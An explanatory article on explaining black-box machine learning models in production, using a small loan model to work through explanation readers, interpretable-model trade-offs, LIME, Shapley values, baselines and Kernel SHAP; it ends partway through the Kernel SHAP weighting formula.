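# Explaining black-box machine learning models and datasets in production systems

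## Deployed models, their data and the people who ask for explanations

A machine learning model is a function that a computer fits to past examples. Organisations apply it to new cases to predict, for example, whether a card payment is fraudulent, how fast a computing job will run or whether a borrower will repay. A model is deployed, or in production, once real decisions depend on its output. Many deployed models are black boxes, meaning that nobody can inspect them and see how they reach their predictions. Explainable AI is the field that tries to give people usable explanations of such models or of the data behind them.

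Explainability has no agreed definition. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, collects several. US regulators define explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD's principles are about whether the people affected can understand how an outcome came about. A bank could fully satisfy the US definition while a borrower it refused still didn't understand why.

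### A loan model small enough to check by hand

A feature is one input variable of a model, such as income or account balance. The running example here is a constructed loan model with two yes/no features. I is 1 if the applicant has a high income and 0 otherwise. D is 1 if the applicant has low debt and 0 otherwise, so 1 is the good case for both. The model computes

score = 0.2 + 0.3I + 0.1D + 0.2ID

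and the lender reads the score as the probability that the applicant will repay. Only four kinds of applicant exist:

| High income (I) | Low debt (D) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

The last term of the formula is an interaction, so it adds to the score only when both features are 1. Because of it, low debt adds 0.1 to the score of someone with a low income and 0.3 to the score of someone with a high income.

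Nobody would use this model to make lending decisions, but readers can check any claim about it by hand, which they can't do with real models. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) specifies a fraud-blocking model with 87 features and 250 decision trees, each up to six levels deep, which scores about 4.2 million transactions a day. Even if all 87 features were yes/no, a table like the one above would need about 1.5 × 10²⁶ rows for the fraud model.

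### One prediction, from application to retraining

A loan applicant with a high income and high debt receives a score of 0.5. The work behind that score starts well before she applies, when the lender collects records of what past borrowers put on their forms and whether they repaid their loans. Staff then turn these records into features, which requires judgement. For example, somebody has to decide where "high income" begins, and the reason for that choice does not appear in the formula.

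Training sets the numbers in the formula, called parameters. Because the formula has four parameters and there are four kinds of applicant, an ordinary least-squares fit makes each score equal to the share of past borrowers of that kind who repaid. People then validate the fitted model by checking it on data not used in the fit, ideally including data from a later period. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is advisory and was issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, generally places validation before a model's first use.

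The lender then serves the model through an endpoint, an address where other software can send a loan application and receive a score. *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2020) describes a design with a second endpoint for explanations. When someone requests an explanation, the explainer sends altered copies of the application to the first endpoint and uses the returned scores to work out how the model behaves on similar applications. A logging component copies each request and response to separate monitoring software so that the checks do not slow down the response. The time available can be very short, as with the fraud model above, which has 200 milliseconds to prepare the features, score the transaction and explain the result.

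The lender compares the 0.5 with a cut-off and approves or declines the application. Lenders commonly label a loan good or bad only after two or three years, whereas an advertising system learns almost at once whether somebody clicked. Until the loans are labelled, the lender can't tell how well the model is doing on recent applicants and can only watch for drift, a change in the live data or in the model's behaviour relative to some reference period. If the lender declines an application, it never learns whether that applicant would have repaid.

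If a loan's outcome becomes known, the lender adds it and the applicant's features to the sample it uses to retrain and evaluate the model. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes this feedback loop. How often a lender retrains the model depends on how fast outcomes come in. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a system that predicts the speed of computing jobs on different hardware. Every night it retrains on a month of records, which cover roughly 750,000 attempts to run a job, and the most recent day is kept aside to evaluate the new model. A lender could not copy this schedule, because almost no loan from the last 30 days has a known outcome.

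Each nightly run in that system saves an unchangeable, versioned copy of the model and switches live software to it. An explanation computed today may therefore describe a different model from the one that produced an earlier score. The engineers keep old versions for only a limited time, after which they cannot reproduce an old result from its saved model. A lender that expects complaints months after a decision has to keep the model version and the logged inputs at least that long. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) treats updating itself as a source of opacity.

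### Two causes of a black box, and why data can be opaque too

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "black box" to mean either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or a proprietary function, which outsiders cannot inspect even if it is simple.

A model can be secret without being complex. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its owner keeps the model private, but *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) points out that its documentation indicates it is not too complex to understand. Publishing the formula would largely solve that problem. If the parameters of a large neural network were published, however, anyone could read them and still be unable to say why a given input produced a given output.

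*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) treats complexity as a spectrum, with a threshold where inspection stops being feasible even for experts. Complexity also does not depend only on the type of model. Linear models are nominally the most readable kind, but the lecture slides in *Explainability and Interpretability*, from a Carnegie Mellon University course on machine learning in production, include one with so many terms that it is hard to understand.

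Businesses commonly use models whose internals they cannot inspect. The Federal Reserve guidance warns that a bank which buys a model may not receive the underlying code, data or methodology. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Firms may be able to inspect some of this third-party AI, so 53% is an upper bound on the share of those systems where a vendor withholds access. Even so, many firms evidently have to answer for models they did not build.

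The reason a model is opaque limits which explanation methods can be used. Someone with full access to a complicated model can use its internals, for instance to compute how steeply the output changes with each input, but someone with access only to an endpoint has to send queries and study the replies. Klaise and colleagues argue that endpoint-only access is the natural situation for deployed models, even inside the organisation that runs them.

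Datasets can also be hard to understand, most obviously because of their size. They have no hidden workings and anyone can read any row, but reading those 750,000 job records at one per second would take almost nine days without a break, and they cover a single month.

Gaps in the data are a harder problem. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) studies one that arises because a lender sees repayment only for the applicants it accepted. The training data therefore over-represents people whom an earlier model or loan officer considered safe. Held-back loans have the same gap, so testing on them tends to overstate how well the model will do on all applicants. Sometimes the reason for a rejection is also missing, as when staff manually turn down applicants with a court judgment for debt and the model has no such feature. Reading every row would not reveal these gaps.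 Kozodoi and colleagues could examine the problem directly only because they had records of loans that a lender had approved at random.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) uses the philosopher Anders Søgaard's distinction between inference opacity and training opacity. Inference opacity means that experts cannot say why an input leads to an output, and training opacity means that they cannot say how the training data led to the parameters. A neural network usually has both, but the loan model has neither because each score is a share of past borrowers.

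### What an explanation describes

A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour overall. For the loan model, "her score is 0.5 because she has a high income but not low debt" is local, and the four-row table is global. With real models, the global explanation has to be a summary, which leaves out detail. For example, if half of all applicants have high incomes, low debt adds 0.2 to the score on average, but it actually adds 0.1 for some applicants and 0.3 for the others.

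Both kinds of explanation describe the model rather than the world it predicts. We can calculate from the formula that the applicant's score would be 0.8 instead of 0.5 if her debt were low, but not whether paying off her debt would make her more likely to repay this loan. The low-debt people in the training data may also have had steadier jobs, and the jobs may have been what mattered. Querying the model cannot rule this out. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), most methods that score features compute associations relative to some reference data, and the results are causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that hold even more rarely.

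People can also make the opposite mistake and treat patterns in the world as facts about a model. By Rudin's account, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and that age and criminal history are correlated with race. The linear model could therefore give weight to race even if COMPAS never uses it. In that case, the explanation would describe the linear model rather than COMPAS, though the COMPAS scores could still be unfair.

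### Three questions behind most methods

Most explanation methods answer one of three questions about a prediction.

A feature attribution gives each feature a score for its contribution to the prediction. For example, a model might give 0.8 to an applicant with high income and low debt and 0.2 to an applicant with neither, which leaves a gain of 0.6 to divide between the two features. Adding high income first attributes 0.3 to income and 0.3 to low debt, while adding low debt first attributes 0.1 to debt and 0.5 to income. The model's formula alone does not favour either order, so the most common remedy, the Shapley value, averages each feature's contribution over all possible orders.

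*Which training examples mattered?* Suppose the lender's records held only ten past borrowers with high income and high debt, and five of them repaid, which gives the score of 0.5. If the lender deleted one who repaid and retrained the model, the score would fall to 4/9, about 0.44. Deleting a borrower with a different combination of income and debt would not change this applicant's score. In a large neural network, almost any training example may affect almost any prediction, and retraining once for each example takes far too much computation, so researchers estimate the effect instead.

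A counterfactual explanation shows what change would alter the output by giving a nearby input for which the decision would have been different. If the cut-off is above 0.5 and at most 0.8, the lender declines our applicant but would have approved her if her debt had been low. CMU's slides give an everyday example, a refusal letter telling an applicant that they would have received the loan with more than $100 in savings.

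*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats the first two questions as one mathematical problem, that of assigning scores to things that could have affected an output. It adds the model's internal components as another set of things to score. A counterfactual is different because it is an altered input, not a list of scores.

The answers can also point to different features. Compared with someone who has neither advantage, the applicant who scored 0.5 gets all of her extra 0.3 from her income and none from her debt. But she could raise her score only by changing her debt, so if she took the attribution as advice, she would focus on the wrong feature.

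### Who asks, and what they do with the answer

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts the people who want explanations into developers (engineers), operators (decision-makers), validators (auditors) and subjects (the people affected).

Engineers want to find and fix faults. They know the software well but often know little about lending or medicine. If a batch of applicants gets oddly low scores, an engineer wants to know whether the model has learned something false or whether one branch has been entering monthly income in the annual field. Debugging is the most common use of explanations in practice, according to interview research cited in the CMU slides.

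Decision-makers such as loan officers, doctors and judges must decide how much weight to give a model's output in a particular case. They know the domain but not the model, and it is often most useful for them to learn what the model leaves out. Rudin notes that COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and that judges are supposed to combine this with the score themselves. A judge who does not know this may assume that the score already includes it.

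Affected people usually have the least technical knowledge and the least access, and they need different kinds of explanation. An applicant whose income the lender recorded wrongly needs to see the value that went into the model so that she can challenge the decision. An applicant whose record is accurate has more use for advice, such as how to reduce her debt, that answers the question on one of the CMU slides: "What can I do to get the loan?"

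Auditors check a model against rules, and may work for the firm, a regulator or an outside group concerned with fairness. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, drawing on guidance for insurance supervisors, note that auditors need more technical detail than customers do. Dhar and colleagues suggest that global methods mostly suit engineers and auditors, while local methods mostly suit decision-makers and affected people. This seems right as a first guess, but auditors can need local explanations too. The compliance officers in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* want tamper-evident logs that let them reconstruct the reasoning behind any single blocked payment, possibly from a model version that is no longer running.

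## Choosing an explanation that answers the question

The right explanation for a refused loan depends on who is asking, but organisations have mostly relied on one kind of explanation. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) gave an early account of how organisations use explanations, based on two sets of interviews.

### What people choose, and why

The first set of interviews was with about twenty data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. Most wanted help with debugging, and one wondered whether five features would work as well as the 60 in use. Others wanted warnings of drift, reasons to give customers, or evidence for the internal audits that financial firms must carry out.

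The second set covered about thirty people at some twenty organisations that had experience with explanations, most of them members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. Feature attribution was by far the most common method, and Shapley values were the most common kind. The main readers were the engineers who built the models, followed by domain experts such as loan officers. Nobody reported deploying a global method, though the study concentrated on local ones and may have missed some global uses.

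Organisations had several reasons for not showing explanations to customers. The explanations often disagreed with what experts believed, and some reflected chance correlations in the data. Some also took too long to compute or risked revealing private information.

In one credit risk case, a firm that Bhatt and colleagues call Organization A helps financial institutions explain their lending models. An institution's data scientists first train a model to the accuracy they want. Before launch, risk analysts stress-test it and read Shapley value explanations to check that it relies on the features a person would use for the same task. People who read the explanations later see each feature's share of the output as a percentage, such as age accounting for 55% of a decision. Customer support staff can use these figures to answer questions, but the institutions do not show them to customers directly.

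LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's outputs near one input. Organization A preferred Shapley values to LIME because LIME's results did not match human intuition. This test is risky because a faithful explanation of a model that has learned something odd will look odd too, and the analysts' review is supposed to catch such models.

The percentages can also mislead. In the loan model, an applicant with high income and low debt scores 0.6 more than one with neither, and the Shapley values split this into 0.4 for income and 0.2 for debt, or 67% and 33%. But a reader can't work out from these percentages that her score would fall by 0.5 if she lost the high income, or by 0.3 if she took on high debt.

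Feature attribution was still the most common method in a more recent survey. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 users of explanation methods about a recent project. Of these, 24 had used feature attribution, with 16 techniques among them, nine had used counterfactuals, and three had traced predictions to training data. Half had written explanations for experts outside machine learning, and ten for non-experts. This could mean that explanations now reach more people than in 2020, but the two studies are hard to compare because 24 of the respondents were academics and only six worked in industry.

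The survey also asked why people chose their method. Eighteen said it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 that it was popular, and 10 that rigorous research supported it. The published answers don't include the method's fit to the question, so we can't tell how many respondents considered that. But eight said they had not known which method to choose, and 15 had not known how to check an explanation's quality.

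### Five things to settle first

Bhatt and colleagues recommend that organisations identify the readers, ask them what they need, and find out what they will do with the explanation. Practical limits matter as well, which suggests a slightly longer procedure:

1. Name the reader. "Customers" is too broad if some want to challenge a decision and others want to qualify next time.
2. Name the decision that the explanation must serve. If the reader would do the same thing whatever the explanation turned out to be, it has no practical use.
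3. List the access available. An endpoint is enough for many attributions and counterfactuals, but tracing a prediction to training examples requires the training data and usually the model's parameters.
4. Set the time allowed. The fraud model described earlier has 200 milliseconds for everything, while an auditor may have weeks.
5. Estimate the cost of a wrong reading. An engineer might lose an afternoon, but an applicant might spend a year paying off a debt that was not the obstacle. The higher this cost, the more testing an explanation needs before anyone relies on it.

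Asking readers what they need may not work if they have never used the system. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows a hospital project in which developers learned little from interviewing clinicians who had not yet tried the AI system. This may be partly because the developers were mostly data scientists with little training in interviewing. Still, it seems sensible to show readers a rough explanation and watch what they do with it.

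Once the question is clear, the choice of method is often straightforward:

| Question | Method | Access needed | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| What information went into this decision? | Logged inputs and model version | Logs | Correct inputs mean a correct decision |
| Which features moved this score? | Feature attribution | Endpoint and reference data | The top feature is the one to change |
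| What change would alter the decision? | Counterfactual | Endpoint | The change is feasible and guarantees approval later |
| Which past cases shaped this score? | Influence of training examples | Training data, usually parameters | Influential cases are similar cases |
| How does the model behave overall? | Global summary, such as each feature's average effect | Endpoint and a representative sample | The average holds for each person |
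| Do some groups fare worse? | Comparison of outcomes by group | Decisions and group membership | The gap reveals its own cause |
| Whom do the data leave out? | Dataset examination | Data and collection records | A large dataset covers everyone |

### Four readers of the same model

Suppose that the lender's cut-off is 0.6.

An engineer notices that many applicants from one branch are scoring 0.3 when they should score 0.8. The engineer computes attributions using a typical approved applicant, with high income and low debt, as the reference, and finds that income accounts for the whole loss of 0.5. They then find annual incomes of around 4,000 in the logs, so the branch has probably been entering monthly figures. They correct a few entries and score them again. If the scores return to 0.8, the diagnosis is right. Attribution suits this job because it shows the engineer where to look, and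 a wrong lead wastes little time.

A loan officer has a few minutes to decide whether to override the refusal of the applicant with high income and high debt, who scored 0.5. The applicant's score is 0.3 lower than that of a typical approved applicant, entirely because of her debt. If the officer knows that the applicant will clear the debt next month, that is a reason to reconsider, but her good salary is not, because it is already included in the score. The officer therefore needs both the attribution and a list of what the model leaves out.

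The reference has to fit the officer's question. The earlier comparison with an applicant who has neither advantage correctly gave all the credit to her income, but that does not help the officer. One lender in the 2020 study judged the attributions it gave its loan officers by completeness, a test that both attributions here pass because their contributions add up to the model's output.

The rejected applicant should first check the inputs the lender recorded. If they are wrong, she needs no further explanation of the model. If they are right, the counterfactual about low debt is more useful. Acting on it could take her months, so she also needs to know that the lender may have retrained the model by then.

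One applicant's attributions cannot show an auditor whether the lender treats groups of people fairly, and even attributions for many applicants may not. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) analysed 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. A simple model that used no sensitive attributes still had a disparate-impact ratio of 0.67, meaning that the disadvantaged group received favourable decisions at about two-thirds the rate of the comparison group. Attribution methods score only the model's own features, so group membership would not have appeared in a list of contributions. The auditor has to compare outcomes by group first, and can then use local explanations to examine particular refusals.

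### Whether to use a black box at all

A lender can avoid many of these problems by using a model that people can read. Rudin argues that such models should be the default for high-stakes decisions. If a simplified explanation matched a black box in every case, it could replace the black box. So the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and its readers usually do not know which.

Rudin also argues that when the features are meaningful, a readable model doesn't have to be less accurate than a black box. Her best-known example is a short list of rules that uses only age, sex and number of past offences, and predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS. She expects such cases to be common, because when many different models fit a dataset almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Analysts can also spot mistakes in a readable model and use what they learn to improve the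 data.

The argument that explanations must be wrong applies most clearly to methods that imitate the black box, such as LIME. It applies less clearly to counterfactuals, because anyone with access to the endpoint can check one by submitting the altered application. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, accept that a counterfactual can be perfectly faithful to a model, though it may still be useless if it requires someone to change their age. They prefer interpretable models where feasible.

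The main objection to Rudin is that readable models lose accuracy, and in lending or medicine even a small loss harms people. Researchers often measure accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). For a lender, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who repaid has a higher score than a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

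For example, suppose the lender has records of ten past borrowers of each of the four kinds, and 2, 3, 5 and 8 of them repaid, as the loan model's scores predict. That makes 18 repayers and 22 defaulters, or 396 possible pairs. The repayer has the higher score in 259 pairs and the two tie in 78. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (259 + 39)/396, or about 0.75. The model gives each group's repayment rate exactly, but two yes/no features can't separate repayers from defaulters any better than this.

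The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the lender removed the interaction term and refitted the model to these 40 borrowers by least squares, the four scores would become 0.15, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75. The order would stay the same, so the AUC would too. But our applicant's score would rise from 0.5 to 0.55, and with a cut-off of 0.52 she would now get the loan.

Alcarva found an AUC of 0.734 for logistic regression, a standard linear method for predicting probabilities, and 0.792 for a neural network. Out of 1,000 random pairs of a repayer and a defaulter, the network would rank about 58 more correctly than logistic regression would. The network was also less fair, with a disparate-impact ratio of 0.58. However, a version trained to reduce the disparity had an AUC of 0.765 and a ratio of 0.84, both better than those of the unadjusted logistic regression.

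This is an advantage for the black box, but logistic regression is a weak representative of readable models because it misses curves and interactions unless an analyst adds them by hand. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns a separate curve for each feature, plus terms for some pairs of features, and adds them up. People can plot each part and read it. The loan model has the same form, with one term for income, one for debt and one for the two together.

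*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for models that predict from tables of data, includes four datasets on consumer credit. These are the AUCs after tuning:

| Dataset | Rows | Linear model | EBM | Best model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveMeSomeCredit | 150,000 | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| credit_card_clients_default | 30,000 | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.788 |
| heloc | 10,459 | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| credit-g | 1,000 | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.795 |

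On the three larger datasets, the EBM eliminates about nine-tenths of the linear model's shortfall. On credit-g, each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.02, which is larger than any of the gaps. These results suggest that much of the gap Alcarva found may come from the rigidity of logistic regression, though only a test on the same applications could confirm this. EBMs do worse on some other problems. On a dataset about whether drivers accept a coupon, the EBM scored 0.807 and the best model scored 0.851.

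Newer black boxes make better predictions than older ones. Tabular foundation models are neural networks that developers train in advance on many tables, so that they can make predictions for a new table without a separate round of training. *TabAbax* (2026) gives the benchmark's rankings as of October 2026, including a measure called improvability. *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines this as the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than a given method's, averaged over datasets, so lower is better. On the 38 classification datasets, where the task is to predict a category such as "repaid" or "defaulted", improvability was 32% for linear models, 22% for EBMs, 19% for LightGBM, a widely used black box built from decision trees, and 4% for LimiX-2, the leading foundation model. On average, then, EBMs perform slightly worse than LightGBM and much worse than the best foundation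 models. These averages cover many subjects, and the gap in lending may be smaller.

In at least one medical case, an interpretable model performed almost identically to a black box. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.843 for an explainable boosting machine (EBM) and 0.844 for TabICL, a foundation model. The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor. That difference could determine which model to use in a service that has to respond in milliseconds.

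Benchmarks cannot settle the whole dispute. They keep the data fixed, so they leave out any gains from analysts who read a model, find a mistake and collect better data. On the other hand, an EBM with 87 curves and dozens of pair terms is readable only one part at a time. Its benchmark score is weak evidence of how accurate a model would be if it were small enough to understand as a whole.

There is also no single best readable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification. Methods that search for very compact models took much longer to train. A lender should therefore try several readable models alongside a black box on its own data and test them all on later loans. Comparing how many defaulting loans each model would approve at the same approval rate is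 more informative than comparing AUCs. If the black box is only slightly better, explaining it probably isn't worth the work.

Sometimes no fully readable model is available. According to Moshkovitz and colleagues, nobody knows how to build a large language model that is interpretable by design. Developers can still make part of a system readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) replaces the last stage of a foundation model so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes in the training data. The resulting model's accuracy on 55 datasets was within 0.2% of TabICL's. A lender could use it to see which past borrowers contributed to a score and by how much. However, a neural network would still determine which borrowers counted as similar.

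Organization B, a company in the 2020 interviews, found another way to make the last stage of its system readable. The system detects drowsy drivers on video, using a separate black-box model for each sign, such as closed eyes or a yawn. A simple model then combines the signs into a judgement. The engineers cannot see how the system recognises a yawn, but they can see how much the yawn counted towards the judgement and check the video for it.

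## Computing feature attributions

A lender that keeps its black box still needs some way of turning a score into a list of contributions. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six methods then in use all explain a prediction with the same kind of formula:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + …

Each z is 1 if its feature is present and 0 if absent. φ₀ is the score with every feature absent, and every other φ is the attribution of one feature. The methods differ in how they choose the φs and in what "absent" means. The loan model can't compute a score without an income, so software that removes the income has to substitute another value.

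The applicant in this section has a high income and low debt (I = 1, D = 1), so her score is 0.8.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs only an endpoint. It works as follows:

1. Describe the input as a list of ones, each standing for something a person can recognise. For a photograph, each entry might be a patch of similar pixels. For the loan model, the two entries are the high income and the low debt.
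2. Make many altered copies by switching random entries to 0, and get the model's score for each copy.
3. Give each copy the weight exp(−d²/σ²), where d is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Distant copies count for less.
4. Select a few features, fit a linear model to the scores by weighted least squares, and report its coefficients as the attributions.

For the loan model, suppose the four combinations appear equally often among the copies, d² is the number of entries switched off, and σ is 1. The original then has a weight of 1, copies with one change have a weight of about 0.37, and copies with both changes have a weight of about 0.14. The fitted model is roughly 0.09 + 0.45I + 0.25D. It gives our applicant 0.79 instead of 0.8 because it has no interaction term.

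These coefficients depend on σ. In a very narrow neighbourhood they approach 0.5 and 0.3, the amounts her score would fall if she lost one advantage and kept the other. In a very wide one they approach 0.4 and 0.2. Each pair correctly describes the model at some scale, but a reader who sees "income: 0.45" without σ can't tell which scale applies.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. A list of image patches can't explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", because the tone is spread across the whole image. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear model will fit it well. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits on the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

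LIME can still reveal serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

### Shapley values

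The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published his method in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. For a model, the players are the features. A coalition S is a set of features whose values are known, and its value v(S) is the expected score given only those features. With M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

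The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is what i adds to the coalition. The formula therefore averages i's contribution over all orderings.

Suppose that the four kinds of applicant are equally common, so the average score is 0.45, and that software fills in a missing feature from the whole population. The coalition values for our applicant are:

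| Known features | Coalition value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | Average of all four scores |
| Income | 0.65 | Average of 0.5 and 0.8 |
| Debt | 0.55 | Average of 0.3 and 0.8 |
| Income and debt | 0.80 | Her own score |

Income adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes second, which averages to 0.225. Debt adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.15 if it comes second, which averages to 0.125. Together they make up the 0.35 difference between the average score and hers.

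The main argument for this average is that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The attributions add up to the difference between the full coalition's value and the empty one's.
- **Symmetry.** Two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same attribution.
- **Dummy.** A feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- **Additivity.** If a game is the sum of two games, each attribution is the sum of the attributions in those games.

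The loan formula shows why these axioms allow only one attribution. We set absent features to 0, so the comparison is with an applicant who has neither advantage. The term 0.3I involves only income, so income gets all of it by efficiency and the dummy axiom. Debt gets the 0.1 in the same way. The 0.2 from the interaction requires both features, so each gets half by symmetry. By additivity, these pieces sum to 0.4 for income and 0.2 for debt. Every coalition game is a sum of pieces like these, so the same argument works for any model.

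Splitting the interaction equally is the most debatable step. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, tested it on 34 people recruited online. In the model they saw, having both a fever and a cough raised a patient's risk from an average of 20 to 80, while either symptom alone gave no risk. Participants most often divided the 60 points equally between the two symptoms. This suggests that the rule matches intuition when two features play identical roles, but it doesn't show that people would agree with it for a large model.

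The axioms also do not determine v. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) argue in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* that the usual choice of v produces misleading results. In one example, a model with two features, the feature that determines the prediction gets an attribution of zero.

### How the baseline changes the answer

The two sets of Shapley values are for the same applicant and model, but they use different baselines. A baseline is the input or set of inputs that supplies the absent values. With the average applicant as the baseline, income gets 0.225 and debt gets 0.125. With an applicant who has neither advantage as the baseline, income gets 0.40 and debt gets 0.20.

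The two results are closely related. If software fills in missing features from a set of baseline applicants, the result is the average of the attributions against each of them separately, as *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves. The four possible baselines for our applicant are:

| Baseline applicant | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt | 0.40 | 0.20 |
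| Low income, low debt | 0.50 | 0 |
| High income, high debt | 0 | 0.30 |
| High income, low debt | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the four | 0.225 | 0.125 |

A feature gets an attribution of zero whenever it has the same value in the baseline as in the input, so a zero in one of the first four rows doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature. Averaging over a set of baselines also hides a lot of variation. Income's 0.225, for example, is the average of 0.40, 0.50 and two zeros.

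The baseline should fit the reader's question. For example, someone who asks why a loan applicant scored better than most needs a representative sample of applicants as the baseline.

### When features are correlated

In real data, people with high incomes often have less debt. In the extreme case, half of all applicants have both advantages and half have neither. The average score is now 0.5. If we know only that our applicant has a high income, there are two ways to fill in her debt.

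The interventional method draws her debt from all applicants. Half of them have low debt, so the coalition value is the average of 0.5 and 0.8, or 0.65. The conditional method draws it only from applicants who match her income. All of those have low debt, so the coalition value is 0.8.

| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.65 | 0.80 |
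| Debt | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Income and debt | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Attribution to income** | **0.20** | **0.15** |
| **Attribution to debt** | **0.10** | **0.15** |

Each set of values adds up to 0.30, the gap between 0.5 and 0.8. Interventional values show how the formula responds when someone changes its inputs separately. They give income more credit because the formula gives it more weight. Conditional values measure how much we learn about the score from knowing each fact. In this population, knowing either fact is enough to work out the other, so they are equally informative.

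The best argument for the interventional method comes from comparing two models. Suppose a second lender uses the formula 0.2 + 0.6I, which ignores debt but gives every existing applicant the same score as the original model, either 0.2 or 0.8. The conditional attributions are therefore still 0.15 for each feature, while the interventional ones are 0.30 for I and 0 for debt. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a feature needs the interventional attributions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that, in general, the right way to drop features is to draw them without conditioning.

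The argument against the interventional approach uses the same pair of models. They differ only in how they score applicants with exactly one advantage, and no such applicants exist. No training data could have shown which model was right about them, so the interventional values depend on scores that nobody has tested. A user who cares about real applicants may reasonably object that the difference between the two models is irrelevant. According to *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023), some researchers also argue that only the conditional approach is consistent with the axioms of probability.

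Conditional values are hard to compute, however, because software has to estimate what the missing features look like for every possible set of known ones. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) finds them highly sensitive to sparse data. Suppose a lender records incomes to the cent and no two applicants have the same income. The only record that matches an applicant's income is her own, so knowing her income alone gives a coalition value equal to her score. If all features are like this, whichever comes first in an order gets all the credit. Averaged over all orders, every feature then gets the same attribution, including any that the model ignores. Methods that smooth over similar applicants avoid this, but the smoothing is itself a model that could be wrong. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses tabular foundation models for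 the estimates.

Experts still disagree about the default. That 2026 paper calls the conditional form standard, while *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends interventional values for models of tabular data, with a discussion of conditional ones where the correlation is meaningful. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice depends on the application. This seems correct. An engineer looking for a bug needs to know what the code does with each input, whereas conditional values are more useful to a researcher studying which facts about borrowers carry information about risk.

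### Kernel SHAP

The number of coalitions doubles with each added feature. Twenty features produce about a million coalitions, and the fraud model described earlier has 87 features. Most practical methods therefore sample coalitions or use the model's structure.

A simple approach is to draw random orders of the features, add the features one at a time in each order, and average each feature's contribution across the orders. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

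Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses a regression like LIME's but with different weights. It samples coalitions, fills in the missing features from baseline inputs, and gets the model's scores. It then fits the additive formula by least squares, giving a coalition of s features the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

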